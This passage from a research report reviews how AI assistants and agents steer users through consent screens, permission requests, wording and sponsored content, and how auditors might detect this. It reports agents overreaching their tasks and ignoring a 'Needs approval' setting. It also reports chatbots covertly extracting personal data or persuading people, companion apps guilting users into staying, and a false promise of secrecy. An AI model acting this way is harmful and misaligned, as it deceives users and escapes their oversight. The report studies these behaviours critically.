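Comparing two buttons in the same screenshot removes some of this effect, but perhaps not all of it. If DeepRare's final rescaling sets the least salient pixel on the screen to zero, it subtracts that pixel's value from both buttons, so the percentage difference between them depends partly on the background. For instance, a raw value of 50 is 25 percent higher than one of 40. If the lowest value on the screen is 10, the rescaling first reduces them to 40 and 30, and the gap grows to 33 percent.

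An auditor could place each pop-up over several typical backgrounds and report the range of gaps in salience scores. Scoring only the pop-up, without the rest of the screenshot, would make results easier to compare between assistants but would leave out the surroundings that users see.

#### Who sees the prompt

Grossman and colleagues' program could load a website and take a screenshot of its banner, but many of an AI assistant's prompts depend on who the user is and what they have been doing. Claude's pop-up appeared only for existing users of certain plans, during a few weeks in 2025. New users made the choice while signing up, and business customers never had to make it. ChatGPT's reminder appears only after a long session. A company may also test different versions on different people, so one auditor's screenshot might not match what most users saw.

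Auditors could keep test accounts on several plans and in several countries, and run them for months. They could also ask the public for screenshots, which would show prompts that the test accounts missed. However, people are more likely to send in screens that annoyed them, and the screenshots may include private conversations.

The main AI assistants might have a few dozen important consent screens between them. An error in scoring one of these could mean wrongly accusing a company, whereas a single error in an audit of 894 banners hardly affects the total. But with so few screens, researchers could test each one on people, which would be better evidence than any score. A saliency model would then be most useful for choosing which screens to test first, or for detecting that a company has changed one.

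### How much of the problem a screenshot can show

In a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit in Washington, D.C., Joshi and colleagues list 37 dark patterns that could occur in AI chatbots. They collected patterns that other researchers had named in websites, games, robots and other technology, kept the ones that could apply to chatbots, and looked for examples.

The original categories group the patterns by the kind of harm, such as lost privacy or unwanted spending. In the table below, this report instead sorts them by the least evidence an auditor would need. Several placements are open to argument.

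| Evidence needed | Patterns |
|---|---|
| A screenshot (9) | Bad Defaults; Confirm-shaming (making refusal sound shameful); Cuteness of Companions; Fake Social Proof; Gamification; Impersonation; Pressured Selling; Reduced Friction; Unrealistic Product Presentation |
| A click path (12) | Address Book Leeching (taking contacts without consent); Bait and Switch; Coercion; Default Sharing; Difficult to Delete; Disguised Data Collection; Free Experience Underpowered; Payment to Avoid Negative Consequences; Personal Information Public; Price Comparison Prevention; Sneaky Purchase; Teasers |
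| The words of a conversation (16) | Agents Playing on Emotions; Auto-play; Disguised Ads; Emotional Manipulation through Hyper-personalization; Hallucinations; Infinite Scroll; Just Between You and Us (false promises of secrecy); Misrepresenting; Obviously Faking Capabilities; Playacting; Privacy Zuckering (drawing out more data than people meant to share); Safety Blackmail (asking for more data when people are under pressure); Selective Framing; Sycophancy; Targeting Users when Vulnerable; Variable Rewards |

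Auto-play and Infinite Scroll are grouped with the wording-based patterns because in a chatbot they take the form of questions and teasers at the end of a reply. On social media they are features of the layout.

Click paths don't fully reveal some of the patterns in the second row. An auditor can see an assistant ask for access to a phone's contacts, but needs company documents or a recording of network traffic to learn what happens to that contact data. Even patterns in the first row can take some clicking to find, because a bad default is visible only on the settings page.

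A salience score applies directly to only one of the 37 patterns, Reduced Friction, which covers making the company's preferred option easier or more obvious. Joshi and colleagues give the break reminder as their example. The score could also help detect two more patterns. For Bad Defaults, it could measure how noticeable the switch is. For Fake Social Proof, it could compare how noticeable a claim and its small print are. The companion app Replika, for example, advertises that "millions" have met their AI soulmates, but the smaller text says only that 10 million people have joined. Anyone can spot most of the other patterns in the first row by looking at the screen, without a model.

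The list counts rare and common patterns equally and includes some that may not exist yet, so the three out of 37 that involve prominence are not necessarily a twelfth of the problem. Joshi and colleagues say that nobody has observed a chatbot charging people to avoid losing something they already have, and that they have no evidence of companies targeting users when they are vulnerable. Luria told 404 Media that dark patterns are common and shape people's use of all the major chatbots. The report's examples show that many of the patterns occur, but the team didn't count how often.

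Measuring prominence could give false reassurance about another case on the list. When someone tries to leave the companion app Cute AI, it offers two choices, "no problem" and "still leave cruelly". If the two buttons had the same size, colour and position relative to the text, a saliency model would score them almost equally.

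## Studies of how people answer permission requests from AI agents

An AI agent can ask for permission many times during a single task, whereas a user might see a pop-up about new terms once a year. Someone who tells an agent to tidy a folder and email a report may have to approve a file search, a deletion and a message within a few minutes. The usual choices are "allow once", "always allow" and "deny".

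The words "always allow" often don't make clear how much the user is approving. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Options, Not Clicks* that many agents apply the permission to a whole tool, such as a program for sending email. If a user clicks "Always Allow" when the agent wants to email a brochure to a customer, the agent can then email any file to anyone without asking again.

Li and colleagues replayed 50 real work sessions from six software developers. The agents made 1,435 tool calls, and 291 of them went beyond earlier approvals, for example by changing files in a different project. If the developers had chosen "Always Allow" the first time each tool came up, none of those 291 calls would have triggered a new request. Li and colleagues used their own permission system's categories to decide which calls went beyond an approval, so another team might get a different number.

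### What a mistaken approval can cost

Mistakenly approving an AI agent's action can do much more harm than accidentally accepting cookies. The user can delete the cookies, although the site may keep the data it has already collected. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents damaging or leaking files, or having flaws that could let them do so. Among the cases where the team could tell whether recovery was possible, 40 percent involved permanent harm, such as the loss of personal documents with no backup, and another 29 percent took substantial effort to repair.

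People are more likely to post about a disaster than about an ordinary afternoon's work, so these reports don't reveal how often approvals go wrong. They do show where the user's review failed. It was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, so there was no request on the screen for anyone to read or for an auditor to score. In 31, the request appeared but didn't tell the user enough to make an informed decision. (The two groups overlap slightly.)

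### Settings that don't do what their labels suggest

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They gave each agent limited access where that was an option, set it ordinary tasks such as drafting and sending an email, and then tried to withdraw the access.

| Agent | Requests during a task | What users could control |
|---|---|---|
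| ChatGPT, chat mode | For every action that needed permission | No way to approve in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | None for actions in its remote browser | No permission settings for that browser |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Frequent by default | Optional automatic review, for all tools or none |
| Claude, chat | Frequent, but not always when expected | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission |
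| Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent | Frequent | No way to withdraw folder access inside the app |

Users mostly had to choose between answering many requests and leaving the decisions to an AI model. Claude didn't always follow their choice. Michael and Roesner set creating email drafts to "Needs approval", but Claude created a draft without asking, and the browser's log recorded that no approval was required. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July 2026.

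The missing request saved the user a click and did little harm in this case, since the user had asked for the draft and nobody had sent it. But someone who picks "Needs approval" because they want to check everything would wrongly believe they were doing so.

Claude Cowork had a similar problem. Its request to delete files in a folder suggested that the permission would end when the user began a new task. New sessions started without the permission, but the old session kept it and could use it again if the user reopened that session.

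Neither mismatch would affect a salience score. An auditor would find them only by trying each setting and watching what the agent does.

### Do people read the requests?

Li and colleagues also ran a user study with 16 people, most of whom used AI agents daily. Before the tasks began, only 3 said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. Yet with a standard set of buttons, participants chose "Always Allow" in only 13.3 percent of their decisions.

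These results may conflict less than they seem to. One click on "Always Allow" prevents many later requests, so even someone who relies on it will click it rarely. People may also take more care when researchers are recording them.

The same participants chose "Always Allow" for 46.3 percent of their decisions when the interface let them limit the permission, for instance to one folder. This suggests people are more willing to give lasting permission when they can see its limits. However, the two interfaces differed in several ways, so the study can't show how much the look of the buttons mattered.

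Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Those respondents could choose more than one answer, and 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skim them and 20.6 percent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that the requests cancel out the time an agent saves, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

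This decline in care under repeated requests is called approval fatigue. Salerno and colleagues connect it with a report that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93 percent of its requests. That figure is weak evidence by itself, because if 93 percent of requests are harmless, a user who reads every word will also approve about 93 percent. To detect fatigue, researchers need to know which requests people should have refused.

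People who approve more actions automatically don't always pay less attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often.

### A simulated day with an overreaching agent

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, designed an experiment in which some of an AI agent's requests went beyond what the user had asked for. The analysis covers 113 people without software backgrounds, who supervised the agent through a fictional day of emails and travel. Of the 18 actions the agent attempted, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a trip budget.

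One group of 34 people answered a request for every action. A second group of 44 decided on ten of the necessary actions, and an AI model had already allowed the other eight. The remaining 35 people first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

The table shows how often people approved each overreach action when they saw a request for it.

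| Overreach action | Asked about everything | AI review first | Own rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add travel insurance for $12 | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy an airport lounge pass for $25 | 32% | 39% | 61% |
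| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

People who answered all 18 requests allowed 94 percent of the necessary actions but only 40 percent of the overreach, and spent about eight seconds on each request, so they were not approving blindly. The group that set its own rules saw fewer requests, about 11 each, yet approved a larger share of the overreach. This suggests that fatigue did not build up quickly, but a session of about 11 minutes can't show how someone will answer the thousandth request.

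The comparison between groups has two weaknesses. First, people who had set a "never" rule didn't see the requests it covered, so only the more willing people answered them. This can't explain the whole difference between the groups, since 60 percent of all the overreach attempted in the rules group went ahead, counting what the rules allowed automatically. Second, Yan assigned only the early recruits at random and put all the later ones in the rules group.

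People also chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left those decisions for later. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, 133 did so because someone had approved a request.

Yan defined overreach by the assigned task rather than by what people wanted, so not every approval was a mistake. Many participants may have been glad to have the agent call the airport.

### Requests that people can't judge

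Yan's requests described each action in plain language, including any recipient or amount of money. Real requests often contain less information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, and some show only the question "Allow this action?" with no context. One prompt in Zhong and colleagues' collection was for approval of a short command that ran a setup script. The command looked routine, but its effects depended on the script's contents, which the prompt didn't show.

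In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much the missing information matters. In one of their examples, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The request looks harmless, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices.

Their 80 participants each made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions, using one of four approval screens.

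| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Plus the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Plus the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the drop in unsafe approvals came from adding information. The last step only reorganised that information and may have had no effect, since the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Hossain and colleagues don't state that they assigned people to screens at random. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, and people may be less alert when nearly all requests are harmless. Still, unsafe approvals fell by 31 points between the first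 screen and the last, and a saliency map of the first screen's buttons would not show that people lacked the facts they needed.

People also struggle to judge which data an agent needs. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people to train an imaginary assistant by answering 20 questions about sharing data. Participants could choose to always share, share this time, refuse this time or never share. Some questions included data the task didn't need, and the team warned participants that this could happen. Even so, 97 percent of them shared unnecessary data at least once.

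In Wu and colleagues' study, participants agreed to share unnecessary data 78 percent of the time when they mistakenly believed it was needed, and 38 percent of the time when they recognised it was unnecessary. In their text, Wu and colleagues describe the 78 percent as the rate for the agent's mistakes in general, but in their table it covers only cases where the participant made the same mistake.

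The type of data also made a large difference. Given the same four options, participants chose "always share" for 56 percent of entertainment data and 22 percent of financial data. An experiment on button design would therefore have to keep the type of data constant.

### Testing the look of the buttons

No published experiment appears to have randomly varied the look of the buttons in an agent's permission request and recorded what people chose. The studies above, several of them small, describe people's habits or compare whole permission systems, so none of them isolates the effect of a prominent button.

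The closest experiment to this topic had AI models, rather than people, answer permission requests. In *Visual Authority Drift*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave three models tasks on web pages with permission dialogs. Each dialog offered the minimum access the task needed, broader access, or refusal. With neutral dialogs, the models chose the minimum in 82, 72 and 88 percent of cases. When the dialog visually emphasised the broader option, those figures fell to 40, 20 and 64 percent. Preselecting the broader option lowered them further, to 38, 12 and 46 percent.

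These effects are far larger than those of highlighting in the cookie-consent experiments on people, so AI models would be poor substitutes for human participants. The results still matter if users let agents answer permission dialogs for them, because a prominent button could then lead an agent to grant broader access without the user seeing the button.

When people answer permission requests themselves, a salience score would be most useful for comparing "always allow" with "allow once". Both let the task continue, so the user's wish to finish it doesn't explain why a designer would make "always allow" more prominent. An auditor who compared only "allow" with "deny" could miss that difference in prominence.

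Even a small effect could matter here because the request keeps coming back. Suppose a user normally presses "allow once", but has a 1 percent chance at each request of pressing a dominant "always allow" button instead. Over 100 requests, the chance of doing so at least once is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or 63 percent. The 1 percent is invented, and habit could make the real chance rise or fall over time. But after that one click, the agent stops asking, so the user gets no further request that might reveal the mistake.

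An auditor would need to record both the salience gap of each request and how often the request appears. A company could measure the effect on people directly by emphasising "always allow" for a random half of its users and showing the other half matching buttons. It should run the test for weeks and count the later actions the agent took without requesting permission, because counting clicks would give "allow once" and "always allow" the same weight.

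## Experiments on steering through wording and conversation

An assistant can also ask for data in the middle of an ordinary reply, without showing any buttons. Suppose a user shares a blood test result and asks why they feel tired. Two possible replies both begin, "Your iron level is a little low, which can make people tired." They end differently:

- **Neutral:** "Your doctor can tell you whether to take tablets or repeat the test."
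- **Pressing:** "Upload your full report now so I can check it isn't something worse."

Both endings have 13 words and 68 characters, so they fill about the same space in the same type. In both cases, the input to a saliency model would be dark letters on a plain background. DeepRare might score a few letters differently, but it doesn't process what the sentences mean. The two saliency maps should therefore be nearly identical, although the second reply may well lead more people to hand over their medical records.

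Some steering in a conversation is visible in a screenshot. If the assistant put "Upload your full report now" in bold or under a heading, the saliency map would change. An auditor could also score product cards, or compare a large "Upload" button with a faint "Not now" among the suggested replies. The order of recommendations is visible too, although a score averaged over flipped screenshots would mostly not reflect it.

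Nobody has tested this invented pair of replies, but in several experiments people used the same chat window and only the chatbot's words, or its instructions, differed.

### Getting people to share personal data

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, built 12 chatbots by combining three language models with four sets of instructions. They randomly assigned 502 people to one chatbot each. One set of instructions told the model simply to chat. The other three told it to collect personal details:

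- by asking directly
- by giving a useful answer first and then asking
- by also sympathising, telling relatable stories and promising confidentiality, which the team calls the reciprocal strategy

More than 90 percent of the people who talked to a data-collecting chatbot disclosed personal data. How much they disclosed depended heavily on the instructions. The effect size (epsilon-squared), calculated from the team's test statistic, is about 0.44, where 0 means the instructions made no difference and 1 means they account for all the variation in people's rankings by amount disclosed.

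Much of this effect probably comes from asking for personal data at all, since the ordinary chatbot rarely did. Comparing the three data-collecting strategies is more informative because those chatbots asked about equally often. The reciprocal chatbots collected less data than the other two kinds, but people considered them less of a privacy risk and were less likely to lie to them. Zhan and colleagues confirmed that 40 people gave false details by checking their answers against recruitment records or spotting obvious inventions. Of these people, 33 had used a direct or useful-first chatbot and 4 had used a reciprocal one.

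People showed discomfort with the questions in about a third of conversations with the direct chatbots, and one said, "I felt like I was being interrogated." Nobody reported discomfort with the friendly, reciprocal chatbots. A company that looked for manipulation by reading complaints would therefore have found only the direct ones.

The team also tried collecting data with a form that offered a more personalised chat in return. Only 24 percent of people disclosed anything on it, compared with 90 percent in the chat. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of chatting, because the form came before the conversation, when people had no question they wanted answered.

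The study was also limited to one session per person. People most often gave their age, hobbies and country, and someone willing to share those details might still refuse to upload a medical report.

### Two examples from commercial assistants

When Joshi and colleagues told Meta AI, a commercial assistant, that they wanted to share a secret, it replied, "your secret's safe with me". They asked whether it promised not to tell, and it answered, "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul." But they report that company staff may routinely read chat logs for moderation, development and research.

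In another test, researchers asked ChatGPT questions about interpreting lab results. It ended its answer by inviting them to share details from any report they had. The researchers classify this as a dark pattern in which a service asks for extra data while a person is under pressure.

The lab-results case can be read innocently, because laboratories use different units and reference ranges, and an assistant often can't interpret a result properly without more of the report. ChatGPT also suggested leaving out the user's name and ID number, which would be unlikely if the aim were to collect as much personal data as possible. Another of the paper's examples, in which ChatGPT and Claude asked for room dimensions after a question about furniture, can also be read innocently. Joshi and colleagues accept that follow-up questions can be helpful, and worry more about persistent ones.

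Meta AI's promise of secrecy is harder to excuse, because the assistant didn't need to promise anything to continue the conversation, and a user who believed the promise would be wrong about who could read the chat. Still, the assistant may have been imitating the way friends talk, and some users would take the promise as a joke.

The team presents these single exchanges as illustrations that another session might not reproduce. They are good evidence that commercial assistants can produce such replies, but they don't show how often this happens.

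An auditor could test whether a request for data is justified by asking the same question with and without the extra data. If a doctor finds the two answers about equally useful, the assistant didn't need the data. It also matters whether the user gets a general answer first and can ignore the request. In the invented pair, the request to see the report might be reasonable, but "now" and "something worse" add pressure and no medical information.

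### Replies to a goodbye

Companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, have a commercial reason to keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six such apps respond when a user says goodbye. An AI model wrote the user's side of each conversation, and after four exchanges the researchers sent a prewritten farewell.

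They judged 374 of 1,000 replies from five of the apps to be emotionally manipulative. The rates ranged from 13.5 percent for Chai to 59 percent for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, is for wellbeing and produced none in 200 replies. (The paper's abstract gives 37 percent as the rate for all 1,200 replies, but with Flourish included it is 31 percent.)

The team then ran an experiment with 1,161 US adults. Each person chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, sent a farewell and received one of six replies at random. In all six conditions, an "End Conversation" button appeared after the reply. In a later study, another 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. That study used a slightly different neutral reply.

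| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| A plea that the chatbot exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| A complaint about not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Role-play of grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
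| A hint that it has "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one. The hint had the largest effect, with a standardised difference of 1.31 in the number of messages (0.8 is conventionally considered large). It was no more likely than the neutral reply to make people want to quit.

The hint added about three and a half messages and 82 seconds. De Freitas and colleagues describe the increase as up to 14-fold, a ratio that is so high because people sent almost no messages after the neutral farewell. Some of the increase is almost automatic, since people have to reply to find out what the "one more thing" is.

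The team read 250 conversations in which people kept writing after a manipulative reply. In about 75 percent of them, people repeated that they wanted to leave, so staying didn't mean they had changed their minds. Many kept writing just to be polite. Reported enjoyment of continuing didn't explain the extra time either.

The main weakness is that participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, and people who actually need to leave might ignore the hint. But random assignment makes the comparison between replies fair. The result is directly relevant to salience audits because an auditor who scored only the exit button would have had little reason to rate one version of this chat as more manipulative than another.

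### Sponsored recommendations

Companies have begun to put ads in AI chat. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Google brought ads to AI Overviews, its AI-written search summaries, on desktop in May 2025. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, and within six weeks they were reportedly bringing in money at a rate of about $100 million a year.

An auditor could score the visual salience of an ad in a separate box beside the answer, but a product can also appear within the assistant's own advice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) directly compared the effects of position and wording. They asked 2,012 US eBook readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, using either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five AI models. They secretly designated a random fifth of the books as "sponsored", so people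 choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time.

| How the sponsored books appeared | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
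| Chatbot told to persuade without people noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of books that were actually sponsored among those a person named as promoted. Anyone who noticed no bias gets a score of zero.

Placing sponsored books first in the chat raised their share about 7 points above chance. In the same interface, telling the chatbot to persuade people added another 34 points, about five times the effect of placement.

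However, the screens were not perfectly matched. When told to persuade, the chatbots wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, so the sponsored book also took up more of the screen. An auditor could therefore detect some of this steering, the visible part, by counting words. A salience score might miss it, because a longer block of text doesn't necessarily score higher. When the chatbots were told to hide the persuasion, the difference fell to 29 words, but the sponsored share was still double the chance rate.

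The experiment is strong evidence that wording influences choices, but weaker evidence that it causes harm. The sponsored books were a random selection, so they were no worse on average than the others. People could swap their book for a $1 bonus, and roughly the same share kept it in every group.

Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created genuine conviction. But only 30 to 39 percent of people preferred the book to a dollar, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. Most participants evidently didn't care much which book they got, and people buying a laptop or choosing a pension might be harder to sway. After participants learned about the promotion, the share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups, compared with 1 point in the search group.

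### Whether labels help

A salience score could usefully assess advertising labels in a chat. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested a chatbot that worked personalised product recommendations into its answers. Their 179 participants used a version with no ads, unlabelled ads or ads with a disclosure. Even with the disclosure, 49 percent noticed no ads. Participants rated replies with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than ad-free ones, but considered the practice manipulative once they learned of it.

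The 49 percent figure is consistent with 29 people out of 59, so the true rate could easily be 10 points higher or lower. The disclosure was in the bottom-right corner of the chat window, and Leiva and colleagues found that the bottom-right quarter of a phone screen drew only 13 percent of fixations. If a disclosure is that easy to overlook, a salience audit could help a company choose a better place for it.

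Putting a disclosure in a better place might not be enough. In the book experiment, the "Sponsored" labels and the warning lowered the sponsored share by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The published standard errors are compatible with a change between a 12-point decrease and a 1-point increase. The team also tested the labelled version about two weeks after the unlabelled one, with newly recruited people, so random assignment doesn't protect this comparison from bias as well as the others.

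Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, separated noticing a label from learning something useful from it. They had 1,500 UK adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a government policy, and measured support for the policy before and after on a scale from 0 to 100. The chatbot used the same instructions for everyone. What varied was the disclosure:

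- With no disclosure, support rose by 12.6 points.
- With a card before the chat and a banner during it identifying the content as AI-generated, support rose by 13.1 points.
- When the card also quoted the chatbot's instructions to persuade people and to hide that goal, support rose by only 6.3 points.

The AI label was hard to miss, and 97.8 percent of the people who saw it recalled it afterwards, although recall is an imperfect measure, since 29.5 percent of the group without a label also remembered one. But nearly everyone in all three groups already knew that they were talking to an AI, so they learned nothing new from the label. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr deliberately chose policies on which chatbots had been persuasive before, and they can't tell which part of the longer disclosure worked. Still, the experiment was large and randomised, so it is good evidence that a prominent label can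 fail to protect anyone.

The longer disclosure may have worked better than the "Sponsored" labels because it described what the chatbot was about to do. A shopper who sees "Sponsored" learns that someone paid to promote a book, but not that the chatbot will make the other books sound worse. The two experiments differ in too many ways to confirm this.

### Spotting a manipulative reply

*The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of replies much like the invented pair about the blood test. The researchers wrote 11 short scenarios based on real incidents, each with a manipulative reply and a neutral one. They tried to keep the two replies similar in length and tone, and asked 34 adults, all under 30, whether either reply seemed manipulative.

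When a chatbot answered a question about bedroom lighting by recommending particular products, 31 of the 34 participants recognised the manipulation. In the book experiment, only 22 percent of the people whose chatbot was told to persuade them reported noticing any bias. One likely reason for the difference is that Shi and colleagues showed the neutral reply next to the manipulative one and asked people to look for manipulation. Someone using a real assistant sees one reply and has nothing to compare it with. The product recommendations were also easy to spot because they appeared as a list of names and prices, which the neutral reply didn't have.

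The study measured whether people recognised manipulative replies, so it can't show which replies would have changed their behaviour. Its totals are also inconsistent. The paper reports that people recognised 310 of 374 manipulative replies, or about 9 of 11 per person, but it also gives an average of roughly 7.5. The counts for individual scenarios are safer to use.

### What a single screenshot loses

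A chatbot's hint that it has "one more thing" to say depends on the user being about to leave, which a screenshot shows only if it includes the user's last message. Users said an explicit goodbye in 23 percent of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12 percent of conversations in two newer collections that De Freitas and colleagues examined. Strong evidence shows that manipulative replies at this moment prolong conversations. But the experiments didn't test the same words at a different moment, so they can't show how much of the effect comes from the timing.

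De Freitas and colleagues tested whether a chatbot gains influence as a conversation goes on. They had 1,160 people chat for either 5 or 15 minutes before saying goodbye, and the hint worked equally well after both. This is fairly strong evidence that the tactic doesn't need a long conversation. It is weak evidence about a companion that someone has talked to every night for a year, or about appeals to guilt, which may depend on a closer relationship.

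**Personalisation.** An auditor's screenshot shows the reply that one account received, and another user might get a different one. In the book experiment, the persuading chatbots tailored their descriptions to the reader 65 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for others. More personalisation was associated with more choices of sponsored books. But the experiment did not control when the chatbots personalised, and they may have done so most often with people who had described their tastes in detail, so there is only moderate evidence that personalisation caused those choices.

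People often don't recognise flattery as manipulation. Only 17 of the 34 participants in Shi and colleagues' study did, even with a neutral reply beside it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people used a chatbot that tended to agree with them. Some saw a banner warning that it might validate them even when they were wrong. The labels changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. Everyone used the same agreeable chatbot, so the experiment is good evidence about the labels but can't show how much the flattery itself influenced people.

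**Omission.** A screenshot of five recommended books doesn't show the thousands that the chatbot left out, or what it could have said in favour of the books it described briefly. Salvi and colleagues found that the strongest predictors of choosing a sponsored book were caveats about the unsponsored books and perfunctory descriptions of them. Praise for the sponsored books was nearly universal, so its effect was hard to measure. These findings are correlations too, and they concern books that the chatbot played down, not ones it never mentioned.

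Users may be able to recover some of what an assistant leaves out. *Just Ask for a Table* tested 12 AI models that were instructed to favour sponsored products, and looked for prompts that users could add to counter those instructions. The best prompt, which asked for a table, cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. A table probably helps because it puts the alternatives and their prices side by side. The tests involved no human participants, so it is unknown whether people would choose differently.

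A voice assistant in a speaker or a pair of glasses may have no screen to capture. The evidence is weakest for voice, because there appears to be no published experiment on conversational steering by a voice-only AI assistant. Joshi and colleagues report that Meta's AI glasses collect voice recordings with no general way to opt out, so people have to delete the recordings one by one, but this concerns data handling rather than persuasion. The order of options might matter more in speech than on a screen, since listeners can't glance back at earlier options, but researchers would have to test this with audio.

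## Tools that detect manipulation by reading text and following clicks

A saliency map leaves out the words on a screen, what happens after a click, and how an assistant replies. Other automated tools examine these directly, but researchers built them for websites or chatbots, so using them on an assistant's consent prompts is still a proposal.

### Reading the words on a screenshot

AidUI, which Mansur and colleagues released in 2023, was an early attempt to detect many kinds of dark pattern automatically. It takes one screenshot and looks for ten patterns, including "attention distraction", its name for using size and colour to promote an option. The program works in four steps:

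1. It searches for telltale icons, such as rating stars and switches that are on.
2. It extracts the text and looks for stock phrases, such as "only", a number and "in stock".
3. It compares the brightness and size of the matching text areas with those of their neighbours.
4. It gives each cue a vote and reports up to two patterns with the most votes.

In a test on 501 screenshots, AidUI found about two-thirds of the 301 dark patterns, and about two-thirds of its detections were correct. It also wrongly flagged about 14 percent of the screens that had no dark pattern. It found all four cases of attention distraction on websites, but only two of nine on phones.

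AidUI relied mostly on words and size to detect patterns. With text alone it found 44 percent of them. Adding brightness raised this to 45 percent, while adding size raised it to 65 percent. In the cookie-banner audit, size had almost no effect on DeepRare's scores, but colour contrast had a large effect. The results don't really conflict, because many of AidUI's ten patterns, such as countdown timers, have little to do with colour.

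AidUI starts from stock phrases, so if a refusal option uses words that aren't on its list, AidUI never compares the option's brightness or size with anything. A salience score doesn't have this weakness, because a person outlines the buttons whatever their wording. Neither method covers patterns that take several screens to appear.

### Clicking through consent banners

UMBRA, the detector that Singh and colleagues used in their 2026 survey of cookie banners, does follow clicks. It finds the banner, sorts its controls into types such as "accept", "reject" and "more options", and tries them. It records the site's cookies when the page loads, after accepting, after rejecting and after closing the banner. Written rules then decide whether each of 19 dark patterns is present. For example:

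- **Preset switches.** Tracking options are already on.
- **Extra clicks.** Refusing takes more clicks than accepting.
- **Fake opt-out.** The site still sets cookies after the visitor refuses.

The survey started with 14,000 websites, but UMBRA loaded 12,090 of them and found banners on 1,960. Refusing took extra clicks in about 60 percent of cases. After a refusal, 58 percent of sites still set cookies from other companies. (The paper also says that 77 percent set first-party, third-party and identifying cookies after a refusal, which can't be true if only 58 percent set third-party ones.)

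The 99 percent accuracy reported in the paper's abstract is UMBRA's best result for a single pattern. Accuracy on the seven patterns in the main results table ranges from 92 to 99 percent. The top result is for a rule that flags banners with no plain definition of cookies. About 490 of the 500 test sites had that problem, so a program that flagged every site would have been right 98 percent of the time. The extra-clicks rule is better evidence for the method because it was 97 percent accurate on a more varied sample.

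One researcher labelled all 500 test sites, and a second checked 50 of them. They worked from UMBRA's own snapshots, so they could have missed cases where it captured the wrong thing. The fake opt-out rule, as described, counts any cookie, so it could wrongly flag a site for storing a cookie that records the visitor's refusal.

An auditor could count clicks and read preset switches on an AI assistant in much the same way. Checking what happens afterwards would be harder, because the company keeps conversations on its own servers rather than in the user's browser.

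### Sending an AI agent to inspect the site

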